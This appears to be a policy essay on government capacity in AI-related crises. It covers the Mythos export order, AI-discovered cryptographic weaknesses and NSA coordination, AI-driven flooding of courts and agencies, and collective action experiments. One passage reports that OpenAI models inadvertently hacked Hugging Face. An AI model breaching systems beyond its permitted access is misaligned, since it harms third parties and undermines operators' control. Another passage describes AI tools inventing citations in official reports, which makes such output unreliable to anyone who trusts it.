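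Governments have often *lost expertise* through their own choices. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 to save money, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lost about a third of its staff in 2025. AI companies make the loss worse by paying far more than governments can. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 percent of new American PhDs in AI went into industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004.

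AI also worsens the problem of *slow law*. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 with almost nothing on general-purpose models. When ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, legislators were still negotiating and had to add rules for such models. The law entered into force in August 2024. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

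### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026, Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it could hack into computer systems. The company gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. The danger extended beyond one company. In a report on research priorities from a meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that new AI models had abruptly increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent.

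Anthropic made the April decision itself, but on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two more models it had just launched. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off all its customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

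The government did not publish the order. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) describes a letter obtained by Reuters in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department require a company to get a licence without first writing a public rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that lawyers questioned whether export law, which had mostly governed the transfer of goods and technical information, covered merely using a model. The department ended the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, according to Digital Policy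 Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

Although new laws are slow to pass, officials decided quickly here by stretching an old one to fit. But the resulting order was crude. It was aimed at foreign spies but also cut off American customers, presumably including some who were using the models to make their software safer. The public can't tell whether the order prevented any harm.

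### The cryptography warning

Encryption protects bank payments and private messages with mathematical problems that are very hard to solve. Governments have been preparing to replace common encryption methods because a large quantum computer could break them. The American standards agency, NIST, published its first replacements, called *post-quantum* standards, in 2024.

AI's progress in cryptanalysis became public on 28 July 2026, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how the company's researchers had used Mythos Preview to find two attacks. One was on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum digital signature method, and the other was a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

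Companies were telling the government more in private. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that talks had been going on since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. They told both the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

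The administration then asked the companies to pause this work, according to VandeHei, who could not establish whether all of them did. The New York Times had reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the agency wanted to confine further research to a small team working closely with it. Although the request is well reported, it has not been officially confirmed, and the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

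The public warning came in a confusing week. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on a type of mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. On Wednesday, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's Monday announcement.

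They apparently meant something else. On Saturday, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that these did not affect the new standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that by then, even cybersecurity experts had struggled to work out how serious the danger was, and Bitcoin's price had plunged.

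The official messages did not actually contradict each other. Replacing encryption takes years, so an organisation may have to start immediately even if nobody can break the old method yet. A rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows why:

*years of exposure = years the data must stay secret + years until the switch − years until someone can break the old method*

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years after they are sent. The hospital will switch to a new encryption method in 4 years, and the old method will be broken in 12. A spy who copies the last records sent under the old method could read them for the final 2 years in which they must stay secret. If AI causes the old method to be broken in 7 years instead, the spy could read them for 7 years. Switching in 1 year instead of 4 would cut that to 4 years.

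The government's timetable was much slower than that. In June, Trump had given agencies until 2030 and 2031 to protect their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish. All three dates fall after his term ends. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems by mid-2027. AI made the government's slow timetable more dangerous, but did not cause it.

### Who had the authority to act

Several bodies could do part of what the situation might require, but none had clear authority over all of it.

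| Who | What they could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Require a licence before foreigners use a model | Export law may not cover research by Americans in the United States |
| NSA | Set encryption rules for the most sensitive government networks | No obvious legal power to stop a company's research |
| CISA | Order civilian federal agencies to secure their systems | Can mostly only advise private companies |
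| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Test models that companies submit voluntarily | Cannot block a release |
| Congress | Create a power to block unsafe models | Had not passed such a law |
| AI companies | Restrict a model or stop their own research | No control over foreign rivals |

To fill some of these gaps, the government relied on promises from AI companies. In September, six companies signed a White House accord that includes independent audits and internal controls. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes these commitments as voluntary, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) concludes that the United States will stick to self-regulation.

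Officials may have had more influence than the table suggests. VandeHei reports that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". A company that depends on government contracts and export licences may find an informal request hard to refuse. But its customers, its competitors and Congress can't challenge a request they don't know about.

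### Did dependence on companies weaken the decision?

Suppose the only laboratory that could test the sauce belonged to the company that makes it. The food agency might get an honest result within hours, but the company would know first and nobody else could check the result. If dependence on AI companies weakens public decisions in a similar way, we should find that officials in the cryptography case learned too late, could not check what they were told, or had no real choice about what to do.

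The public can't tell whether officials learned too late. Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses "promptly" but are withholding the exact dates of discovery. If the private talks began in the summer, they started between about ten weeks and five and a half months before the public warning. The talks may have covered general progress at first and the specific weaknesses later. It is also unclear how much of any delay was due to the companies and how much to the government.

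NSA officials could probably check what the companies told them. A complete attack on a cipher is easy to verify because anyone with the code can run it, but checking a subtler result takes experts, which the NSA has. VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to probe the best models for dangers. Legislators and most other agencies had to trust the companies or the NSA, as did foreign governments unless the NSA shared the details. None of them had access to the unreleased models that had found the weaknesses.

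Without its own models, the government had fewer choices. It could warn people and ask for a pause, but the companies decided who worked on the problem and had a say in what the public learned. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to convince investors that their businesses are sound while assuring governments that their models are safe. Their interests were mixed, because dramatic discoveries may impress investors but can also invite regulation.

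The evidence for the claim is therefore mixed. Dependence clearly made the decision harder for outsiders to scrutinise, but it is much less clear that it made the decision worse. In June, the government had imposed its own judgement on a company through a sweeping order that lasted 18 days. More independence would help a government only if it also had the expertise and legal powers to use that independence well.

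### The case for private coordination

There is a good case that the system worked. Security researchers normally tell whoever can fix a flaw before they tell the public, because publishing the details would help attackers. The companies did much the same here, restricting access to the findings and reporting them. The government issued a warning, and PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that technology companies supported it. As far as the public knows, nobody had used the weaknesses in an attack. VandeHei calls this "smart, proactive thinking". A public hearing in August might have shown rival governments where to look for the weaknesses.

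The timing was also lucky. After Anthropic's July results, the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world was already replacing its old cryptographic methods. Officials could tell people what to do as soon as they announced the problem. They would have no such advice ready for a danger where no replacement technology existed.

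The companies also had good reason to cooperate, because the weaknesses threatened their own systems and were not their fault. A company's willingness to cooperate is tested more when the danger comes from its own product. In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The admission is to OpenAI's credit, but it came from the company responsible, about a month after the hack.

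Private coordination also covers only the companies that take part. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. If that gap applies to cryptography, secrecy would give defenders at most about a year before the discoveries could be repeated by others, who would have no duty to tell the NSA.

### In-house experts and mandatory reports

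*In-house technical bodies* would reduce the government's dependence on companies for facts. A civilian body with secure access to unreleased models could repeat a company's tests and tell ministers whether a danger is real. It would have to pay salaries closer to those in industry, and some of its best people would still leave. Staff who hope to join an AI company later might treat it leniently. The body would still need companies' models, so a legal right to test them would make it much stronger.

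Relying on an existing spy agency is quicker but has a different drawback. The NSA protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it has a reason to keep some security flaws secret. It reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling the company. Hackers had obtained the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, and in May 2017 the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt hospitals across England. A civilian body would have less reason to hide a flaw, but it might take years to match the NSA's expertise.

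*Mandatory incident reporting* is cheaper and would have helped in this case. If companies had to send a regulator a confidential, dated report of each serious finding, an auditor could later check whether they had reported it promptly. The regulator might also notice if several companies made the same kind of discovery.

California already requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. But its definition of an incident probably doesn't cover a mathematical discovery, which harms nobody by itself. A useful rule would have to cover dangerous findings as well as accidents.

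Reporting also has drawbacks. A collection of unpublished weaknesses would be an obvious target for spies, companies might report trivial matters to protect themselves, and a small agency could struggle to read everything. Punishing companies for what they report would discourage them from looking for problems. The United States keeps its confidential reporting system for pilots largely separate from enforcement for a similar reason. Reporting rules can also take years to finish. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyberattacks within 72 hours, but CISA had still not issued the final rule by the end of 2025.

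### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

*Standing emergency powers* would let a government act before it can pass a new law. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe AI models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would also override state AI laws, so gaining this federal power might mean losing rules like California's. *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (EIN Presswire, 2026) reports that, after the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

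A clear legal power would be better than a stretched export rule, because everyone would know who could use it and how to appeal. Officials could still block a safe model by mistake, or use the power to punish a company they disliked. In-house experts would make mistakes less likely but would not stop deliberate abuse.

Emergency powers are also easier to grant than to remove. Tsebelis's theory helps explain this, since veto players protect the policy already in force. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 partly to stop emergencies from lasting indefinitely. But President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and every president since has renewed it. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, and overriding the veto requires two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019, Congress voted to end the emergency Trump had declared at the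 Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him.

An automatic end date reverses this advantage, because supporters of the power then have to win a vote to keep it. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers lapsed in March 2022. But the US Congress repeatedly extended surveillance powers it had passed as temporary measures after the September 2001 attacks, before letting some of them lapse in 2020.

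A power to block AI models could have a much shorter limit. An order might last 30 days, and only the legislature could extend it. Officials would have to publish their reasons, and a court would hear appeals quickly. A gridlocked legislature might let a restriction lapse while it was still necessary, but that risk seems worth taking for most orders, since officials could issue a new one if they had new evidence. The June order ended after 18 days, well within such a limit, but the broad reading of export law behind it remains available to any future commerce secretary unless a court or Congress rejects it.

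## Carrying out the decision: public services under a flood of requests

On Thursday morning the minister signs the recall order. The food agency now has to send inspectors to shops, help clinics get antitoxin and answer everyone who writes to it. The government has also promised to refund every jar and to pay the factory's workers while production stops. The office that handles these claims has lost staff to budget cuts and shares its phone lines with the recall team. In earlier recalls, most households never asked for a refund because the form took half an hour and a jar cost four euros, but this time a chatbot can fill in the form.

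### Effort as a way of rationing

Many public services charge little or nothing, but using them takes enough effort to keep some people away. The political scientists Donald Moynihan, Pamela Herd and Hope Harvey call this effort *administrative burden*. It includes finding out that a service exists, collecting the right documents and coping with the stress of asking. *Administrative friction* is a broader term for anything that makes a request slower, harder or more expensive to submit, including fees and identity checks.

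In a simple model, people apply if

*chance of success × value of success > cost of applying*

When applying takes less effort, public services receive more weak requests as well as more valid ones. A household with a 90 percent chance of getting four euros back can expect 3.60 euros. If the form takes half an hour and the household values its time at 10 euros an hour, that time is worth 5 euros, so it doesn't apply. If a chatbot cuts the work to three minutes, the time is worth only 50 cents, and the household applies. So does a household that has lost its receipt and has only a 20 percent chance, because it can still expect 80 cents.

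Few people make this calculation, but Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, think it often describes the behavior of large groups accurately. They cite a Boston app for requesting city services, which raised the number of reports by 33 percent without using chatbots.

The effort of applying is a poor filter because it also stops people who are entitled to help but are ill, busy or bad at forms. Some governments know this and still don't make applying easier. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past, so if everyone who qualifies claimed with AI's help, the budget would be too small. Part of any surge in requests may therefore come from people claiming help they were already legally entitled to.

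### More requests and longer requests

*Agentic flooding* is a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI use, that strains a public service. Schmitz and colleagues use the term for requests made with ordinary chatbots as well as claims that AI agents file by themselves. In nearly all their cases, a person used AI to write something and then submitted it by hand.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about European Union bodies, mainly got more requests. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026) reports that the office handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54 percent, partly because AI tools had suggested the office to people looking for help. Inquiries rose by only 19 percent, to 492, so the extra complaints led to relatively few extra investigations, but staff still had to read those complaints.

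Other services get longer requests. Saxony's social courts have received claims of up to 300 pages, according to Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026). CMS's *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints* describes long, confidently worded complaints to British schools that misstate the law. In New Zealand, a tenant used AI to claim $40,000 over problems that included unsafe drinking water and a broken dryer. Somebody had to find the tenant's valid complaint in the paperwork, and the tribunal awarded $80 (The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*).

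Repeat filings and very long claims need different remedies. A limit of one claim per person would reduce repeat filings but would not shorten a 300-page claim. That would take a page limit, which would not stop anyone from filing repeatedly.

### A search across twelve countries

Schmitz and colleagues looked for floods of requests to government services in 12 countries, including Germany, Brazil, Japan and the United States. They divided the services into 13 areas, such as benefits, tax, courts and public consultations. For each area in each country, an AI model with web search suggested services that might be affected, 2,288 in all. AI models then gathered evidence on most of these, and a human reviewer decided which to keep.

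To qualify, a case needed a specific and plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and a government body or reputable outside source that blamed AI for the change. Only 84 candidates, or 3.7 percent, met all three conditions, and they came from 11 jurisdictions.

In 87 percent of the 84 cases, the main cause was easily produced text that sounded legally competent. Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, and both changes occurred in 42. Courts and legal services were the most common area, with 19 cases. Most users seemed to act in good faith, but some did not. In Brazil, for example, people used AI-generated medical certificates to try to get disability benefits.

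This is good evidence that officials in many places think AI is adding to their work. It can't show that they are right, because the search kept only cases in which somebody had blamed AI, rightly or wrongly. The search also left out services where many people used AI and nothing went wrong, so there is no comparison group. Only 25 of the 84 cases have yearly figures, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

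Schmitz and colleagues reply that any other explanation would require officials in different countries and services to have made the same mistake independently. That is a fair point, but these officials may not be very independent. They read similar news, and blaming AI for a backlog is more comfortable than blaming their own agency's errors. The 87 percent may also be too high, because readers can often recognise a long AI-written letter but not a short form that AI filled in.

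In an American study of lawsuits by people without lawyers, Anand Shah and Joshua Levy ran 1,600 randomly chosen court documents through an AI-text detector. The share it flagged rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 18 percent in 2026, according to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026). Detectors make mistakes, but a steady rate of false alarms would not produce such an increase. More people were therefore using AI to write court documents, though some of them might have sued anyway.

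### Germany's social courts

German social courts hear disputes over matters such as unemployment benefits, wheelchairs and parental allowances. People seldom pay to use them and don't need a lawyer, so AI-written claims are easy to file there. Schmitz and colleagues report that some of these courts largely attribute a 55 percent rise in caseload in 2025 to AI.

That figure is the rise in *urgent* applications in one state, North Rhine-Westphalia, according to Neue Richter*innenvereinigung's *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), a statement from an association of judges that attributes the rise only partly to AI. An urgent application asks for a provisional ruling because the applicant can't wait for a full one. Ordinary claims in the state rose less, by 9 percent to 66,308, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026).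 The state's courts had received more than that in every year from 2014 to 2021. Nationally, a survey by a judges' journal found that ordinary claims rose by 10 percent and urgent ones by 47 percent, as Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026) reports. Hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit (2026), the social court system in Hesse, reports that its cases rose by almost 20 percent in 2025, after several years of decline.

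AI very probably explains some of the urgent applications. The judges' association says that chatbots advise people to go to court before they have applied for the benefit. But hardship is another serious explanation. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports that urgent court cases against jobcentres, which pay basic income support, were 125 percent higher in the first seven months of 2026 than a year earlier. The study behind this figure suggests that growing financial pressure on poor households may be one reason.

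Nobody counts AI-written filings in these courts, so the two explanations are hard to separate, but success rates would help. If AI mainly brought in hopeless claims, the share that succeed should fall while the number that succeed stays about the same. If jobcentres were making more mistakes, the number that succeed should rise. Richterbund Hessen's *Justiz im Wandel* (2026) says that most AI-written claims currently fail, but about two thirds of all claims against jobcentres failed in 2025, so this doesn't show that AI-written claims fail more often than others.

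### Australia's information requests

The Australian government cited AI as a reason to charge people for requesting official documents. Health Minister Mark Butler said that ministers were "being inundated by anonymous requests" and that many surely came from AI or bots (Region, 2025). He also said the government didn't know where the requests came from, so it is unclear how he could be sure that AI or bots sent many of them.

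Australia's Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025 would have banned anonymous requests. The House of Representatives passed it in November 2025, but the government withdrew it from the Senate in March 2026 (Parliament of Australia, *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025*, 2025). The minister Katy Gallagher said it lacked the votes (OpenAustralia, 2026). The opposition, the Greens, independents and transparency groups had all objected to it (InDaily Queensland, *Labor scraps controversial freedom of information bill*, 2026).

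Agencies received 34,706 requests in 2023–24. Parliament of Australia figures show they fully or partly granted about three quarters of those they decided. A fee would therefore have applied to many requests that deserved an answer.

### How a queue gets out of hand

A small increase in requests can cause a large delay in an office that is already busy. In the simplest model of a queue,

*average time in the system = 1 ÷ (cases the office can handle per day − cases arriving per day)*

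The time includes waiting and handling. Suppose the claims office can handle 100 ordinary cases a day. The table shows what happens as requests increase in number or length.

| Cases arriving per day | Cases the office can handle per day | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.05 days on average, or 24 minutes of an eight-hour day |
| 95 | 100 | 0.2 days on average, or about an hour and a half |
| 124 | 100 | Backlog grows by 24 a day, to 720 after 30 days |
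| 80, each taking 20% longer | 83.3 | 0.3 days on average, or nearly two and a half hours |
| 80, each taking 50% longer | 66.7 | Backlog grows by 13.3 a day, to 400 after 30 days |

When cases rise 19 percent, from 80 to 95, the average time quadruples. At 124 cases, a rise of 55 percent, the formula no longer applies because the office never catches up. Somebody who applies on day 30 waits about seven days. If arrivals then return to 80, the office can clear only 20 old cases a day and needs another 36 days to remove the backlog.

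The model assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate and that the time each takes varies at random around a fixed average (an exponential distribution). It treats the staff as one team working through the cases in order of arrival, and it assumes that nobody gives up, sends a second copy or works overtime. Real offices can borrow staff or simplify checks, which makes waits shorter than the model predicts. But in a crisis, requests arrive in bursts and people write again when they get no answer, which makes waits longer than it predicts.

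Real queues can also start out very long. At the end of 2025, North Rhine-Westphalia's social courts had 84,702 claims pending, about 16 months' work at that year's pace. The backlog had grown by about 3,500 over the year. The courts closed 5 percent fewer claims than in 2024, and if they had closed as many, the backlog would have grown by only about 300. The figures don't show whether urgent applications took up the judges' time or something else slowed them.

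Urgent requests can make delays worse for everyone else. Richterbund Hessen reports that people almost always file AI-written claims as urgent cases, so they are handled before older claims that are often vital to the people who filed them. Suppose 20 of the office's 80 daily cases are urgent and 60 are ordinary. If urgent cases rise by 125 percent, to 45, the office can still handle all of them the same day. That leaves time for only 55 of the 60 ordinary cases, so the backlog grows by five a day.

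### What might happen in a crisis

Schmitz and colleagues studied services in ordinary times. Their 13 areas leave out disasters and emergencies, although the US government's website has a category for them. Applying their work to a crisis therefore means inferring that an emergency would increase several kinds of request at once while taking staff away from handling them.

In the botulism case, the food agency could receive refund claims, workers' applications for lost wages, appeals from shops that inspectors had fined, and tips about other possible patients in the same week. AI would make each of these easier to write. If the same forty people handled everything, a tip about a sick family in a fifth town might sit behind 3,000 refund claims. Someone could die if the agency read that tip a day late, while a refund paid a month late would only be annoying.

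An attacker could cause a flood of requests deliberately. A few of the 84 cases involve organised campaigns, such as mass challenges to American voters' registrations. Somebody who wanted the recall to fail could send the agency thousands of plausible reports of illness, each different and each needing a phone call.

The pandemic is a reason for caution about this inference, because it showed that a crisis can reduce some kinds of demand. New claims in North Rhine-Westphalia's social courts fell by 9 percent in 2020 and 8 percent in 2021. The courts also closed almost 10 percent fewer claims in 2020, but because fewer arrived, the backlog hardly changed. New claims may have fallen partly because people found it harder to get advice or prepare a claim. If so, chatbots could make both easier in the next crisis and claims might not fall as much, but nobody has tested this.

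If a flood of requests did slow a response, the total backlog would be a poor measure of the delay, because it would count unpaid refunds along with unread tips. An agency should record how long the oldest unread tip has waited, how many staff hours an average request takes, and how many people it has moved from the recall to the post room.

### Why the risk may be manageable

Schmitz and colleagues do not think flooding poses a severe operational risk to governments. The strain they found was mostly moderate, and governments have coped with similar surges before, such as mass comment campaigns. They expect fees, limits on the number of requests, identity checks and similar measures to stop most floods. Governments had already taken such measures in 14 of the 84 cases. In Japan, for example, officials blocked certain internet addresses from submitting to a consultation.

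Several German courts have coped without new barriers. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* reports that urgent applications rose by 53 percent, which the court largely attributes to AI. Yet its backlog grew by only 4.4 percent, and cases took less time than the year before. At Detmold, new cases rose by 11 percent, but the court closed more than it received (Sozialgericht Detmold's *Geschäftsentwicklung des Sozialgerichts Detmold im Jahr 2025*). But the president of Germany's Federal Social Court warned in August 2026 that urgent AI-written cases could block the justice system (Rath (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*).

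The reassuring conclusion depends on how quickly governments can add friction. Blocking an internet address takes minutes, but a fee may need a new law. Schmitz and colleagues list Australia's fee among responses that appear effective, but the bill to create it failed. In November 2026, Germany's state justice ministers were still only examining a charge for AI-written urgent applications, and their resolutions are not binding (Schebitz, 2026, *Justizministerkonferenz 2026*). Neither country could have relied on a new fee in an emergency that year.

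Limits on the number of requests also don't make each request shorter. In 34 of the 84 cases, requests became longer or more complex without becoming more numerous. An office would need page limits or a structured form to handle these. Schmitz and colleagues did not measure how well any government's response had worked, so their confidence comes mainly from history. They also recommend auditing services for weaknesses before a surge begins.

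### Who the barriers keep out

Friction deters people according to their money, time and skill, which may have little to do with whether their request is valid. Suppose 300 people want to challenge a jobcentre's decision and 100 of them are right, roughly the success rate in German courts. If a fee deters half of those who are right and half of those who are wrong, judges have 150 fewer cases to read, but 50 people lose money that the law entitles them to. Wealthier people with weak claims can still pay the fee. Sell reports that official errors or omissions led to about half of the successful objections to jobcentre decisions in 2025, so a fee would also leave some of the government's own mistakes uncorrected.

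Refunding the fee to people who win would help, but someone asking for an urgent ruling because the rent is due may not have the money to pay it upfront. Charging for a welfare application is also illegal in many places.

Other barriers exclude different people. Applying in person is hard for someone who uses a wheelchair or looks after small children, and it may be dangerous during an epidemic. A digital identity check protects against applications under thousands of false names, but a family that lost its documents in a flood may be unable to pass it. A ban on anonymous messages would stop some bots, but it could also silence a worker who wants to report dirty jars at the sauce factory.

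AI helps some people who used to find it too hard to make a request. The German judges' association says that chatbots can be useful to people who struggle to describe their circumstances in German. It proposes offering applicants simple online access to the courts, with built-in help so that they ask for the right thing and attach the right papers. That would reduce the work per case without turning anyone away, but it would take time to build. Better human advice could do the same, though Germany has only about 1,600 lawyers who specialise in social law, according to a Bundestag paper.

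The food agency could treat requests differently according to how much harm a delay would cause. It could ask for a receipt and proof of identity before paying a refund, but accept a tip about illness from anyone, by phone, in any language. If refund requests still overwhelmed the staff, the agency could postpone all refunds until the recall was over.

### AI inside the agency

Governments can also use AI to handle requests faster. In 21 of the 84 cases, they introduced AI tools explicitly in response to floods of requests. British planners use one to analyse public comments, and Brazilian officials use another to detect fake medical certificates. Nearly all these tools do one step of the work.

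Speeding up one step of a case shortens the whole case by a smaller proportion. Suppose reading takes up 40 percent of the time that the claims office spends on a case, and AI halves it. Each case then takes 20 percent less time, so the office can handle 125 cases a day instead of 100, barely enough for the 124 that arrive. The backlog would stop growing, but in the simple model the average case would take a full day, compared with 24 minutes before the surge. If checking the AI's summaries took even a few minutes per case, the backlog would start growing again.

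In September 2026, conservative lawyers in Bavaria called for AI assistants in courts and public offices, Bayerische Staatszeitung reports. One lawyer said the courts needed "equality of arms" with people who file AI-written documents. A court president at the same event said Germany's constitution does not allow AI to replace a judge's decision. Judges and officials therefore need to know when to distrust the tools. *Artificial intelligence in court*, from heise, describes plans to train judicial staff in the technical, legal and ethical issues.

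An AI summary is especially risky when a weak claim contains one good point. If the New Zealand tenant's tribunal had relied on a summary, it might have dismissed the whole claim as exaggerated and missed the $80. Claimants who expect AI to read their letters may also add every argument that might make it into the summary. Claimants would then use AI to write long letters that officials use AI to summarize.

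AI tools also invent sources. heise's *AI hallucinations in court* reports that legal scholar Damien Charlotin's database listed more than 1,300 court cases involving AI errors by April 2026. Governments have made the same mistake. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five incidents in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or quasi-official documents.

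In May 2025, a White House commission on children's health published a report that cited several studies that do not exist. Some references contained traces of ChatGPT. The White House called the errors formatting issues and issued a corrected version. Later that year, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee for an Australian government report on automated penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte had used an AI model for part of the work, and the report cited nonexistent papers and misquoted a court judgment. The government said that correcting the errors did not change the report's recommendations.

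That may be true, and an invented citation does not make a conclusion false. But it shows that nobody checked that part of the document, and in a crisis it would give opponents an easy reason to reject the rest. If the food agency's advice on antitoxin cited one imaginary study, the regional newspaper that called the recall an attack on local jobs would probably report the error on its front page.

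Invented references are easier to catch than most AI errors, because anyone can try to open the source. One person could check forty references in two hours, at three minutes each. An agency that can't spare two hours could limit its citations to the few sources its staff have read.

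## Getting people, companies and states to cooperate

By Friday, inspectors have cleared the jars from most shops in the country. But the food agency can't search people's kitchens, and it has no authority in the eight other countries where supermarkets sell the sauce. The rest of the response is a collective action problem, because households, rival supermarket chains and neighbouring governments would each rather wait for the others to act first.

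### Free riding and how groups overcome it

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act for their common interest unless somebody forces them to or rewards them for it. They would rather *free ride*, or enjoy a benefit without helping to provide it. For example, a supermarket chain that hides its delivery records still gains if its rivals' records lead investigators to a bad batch of food.

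In *Crowding out Citizenship*, Ostrom (2000) reviews evidence that Olson was only partly right. In one-round experiments where a selfish player would give nothing, between 40 and 60 percent contribute. Contributions fall over a ten-round game, but in games of up to 60 rounds they stay between about 30 and 50 percent until shortly before the end. Players also spend their own money to fine people who contribute little.

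Ostrom explains this by arguing that many people are *conditional cooperators*, who contribute as long as others do. They do better than selfish people when they can recognise one another, but worse when they know nothing about one another. Reliable information about other people can therefore matter as much as rewards and fines.

Ostrom also studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that local people had managed for generations. The ones that lasted tended to have clear limits on who could use the resource and rules that suited local conditions. Users helped to make the rules, and the monitors answered to them. Penalties started small, disputes were easy to settle, and the government respected the users' right to organise. Larger systems grew out of smaller ones. A group that forms during an emergency has no time to develop most of this, so it must rely largely on arrangements that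 already exist.

Outside incentives can also backfire. In one Swiss region, 50.8 percent of people surveyed said they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community, but only 24.6 percent said so when the offer included substantial compensation. A food agency that pays people to throw away jars might likewise lead them to see a civic duty as a bad deal.

### The collective-risk game

In 2008, the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues published an experiment about a danger that people can avoid only by acting together. Each of six students received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the group paid in at least €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they risked losing all of it.

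Five of ten groups reached the target when that risk was 90 percent, compared with one of ten at 50 percent and none at 10 percent. The result at 10 percent makes sense, because a student who paid nothing would keep €36 on average, compared with €20 for one who paid a fair share. But at 90 percent, the five groups that failed would have done better by reaching the target.

*Cooperation in the face of disaster* explains that such games have more than one stable outcome. Nobody gains by paying less when everyone pays just enough, or by paying alone when nobody else does. The outcome a group reaches depends partly on what its members expect one another to pay.

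### When nobody knows how much is enough

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg varied what players knew about the danger. Players still cooperated when they were unsure how bad the loss would be, but not when they were unsure how much the group had to contribute to avoid it.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested how much uncertainty it takes to stop cooperation. It put 500 German students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Some groups knew they needed 150 chips, while others knew only a range around 150.

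An expensive chip costs its buyer 95 cents after the 5 cents that come back. If the range is 10 chips wide, each extra chip within it cuts the risk of the loss by a tenth, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip is worth only 75 cents. Buying pays when

*€15 ÷ width of the range > €0.95*

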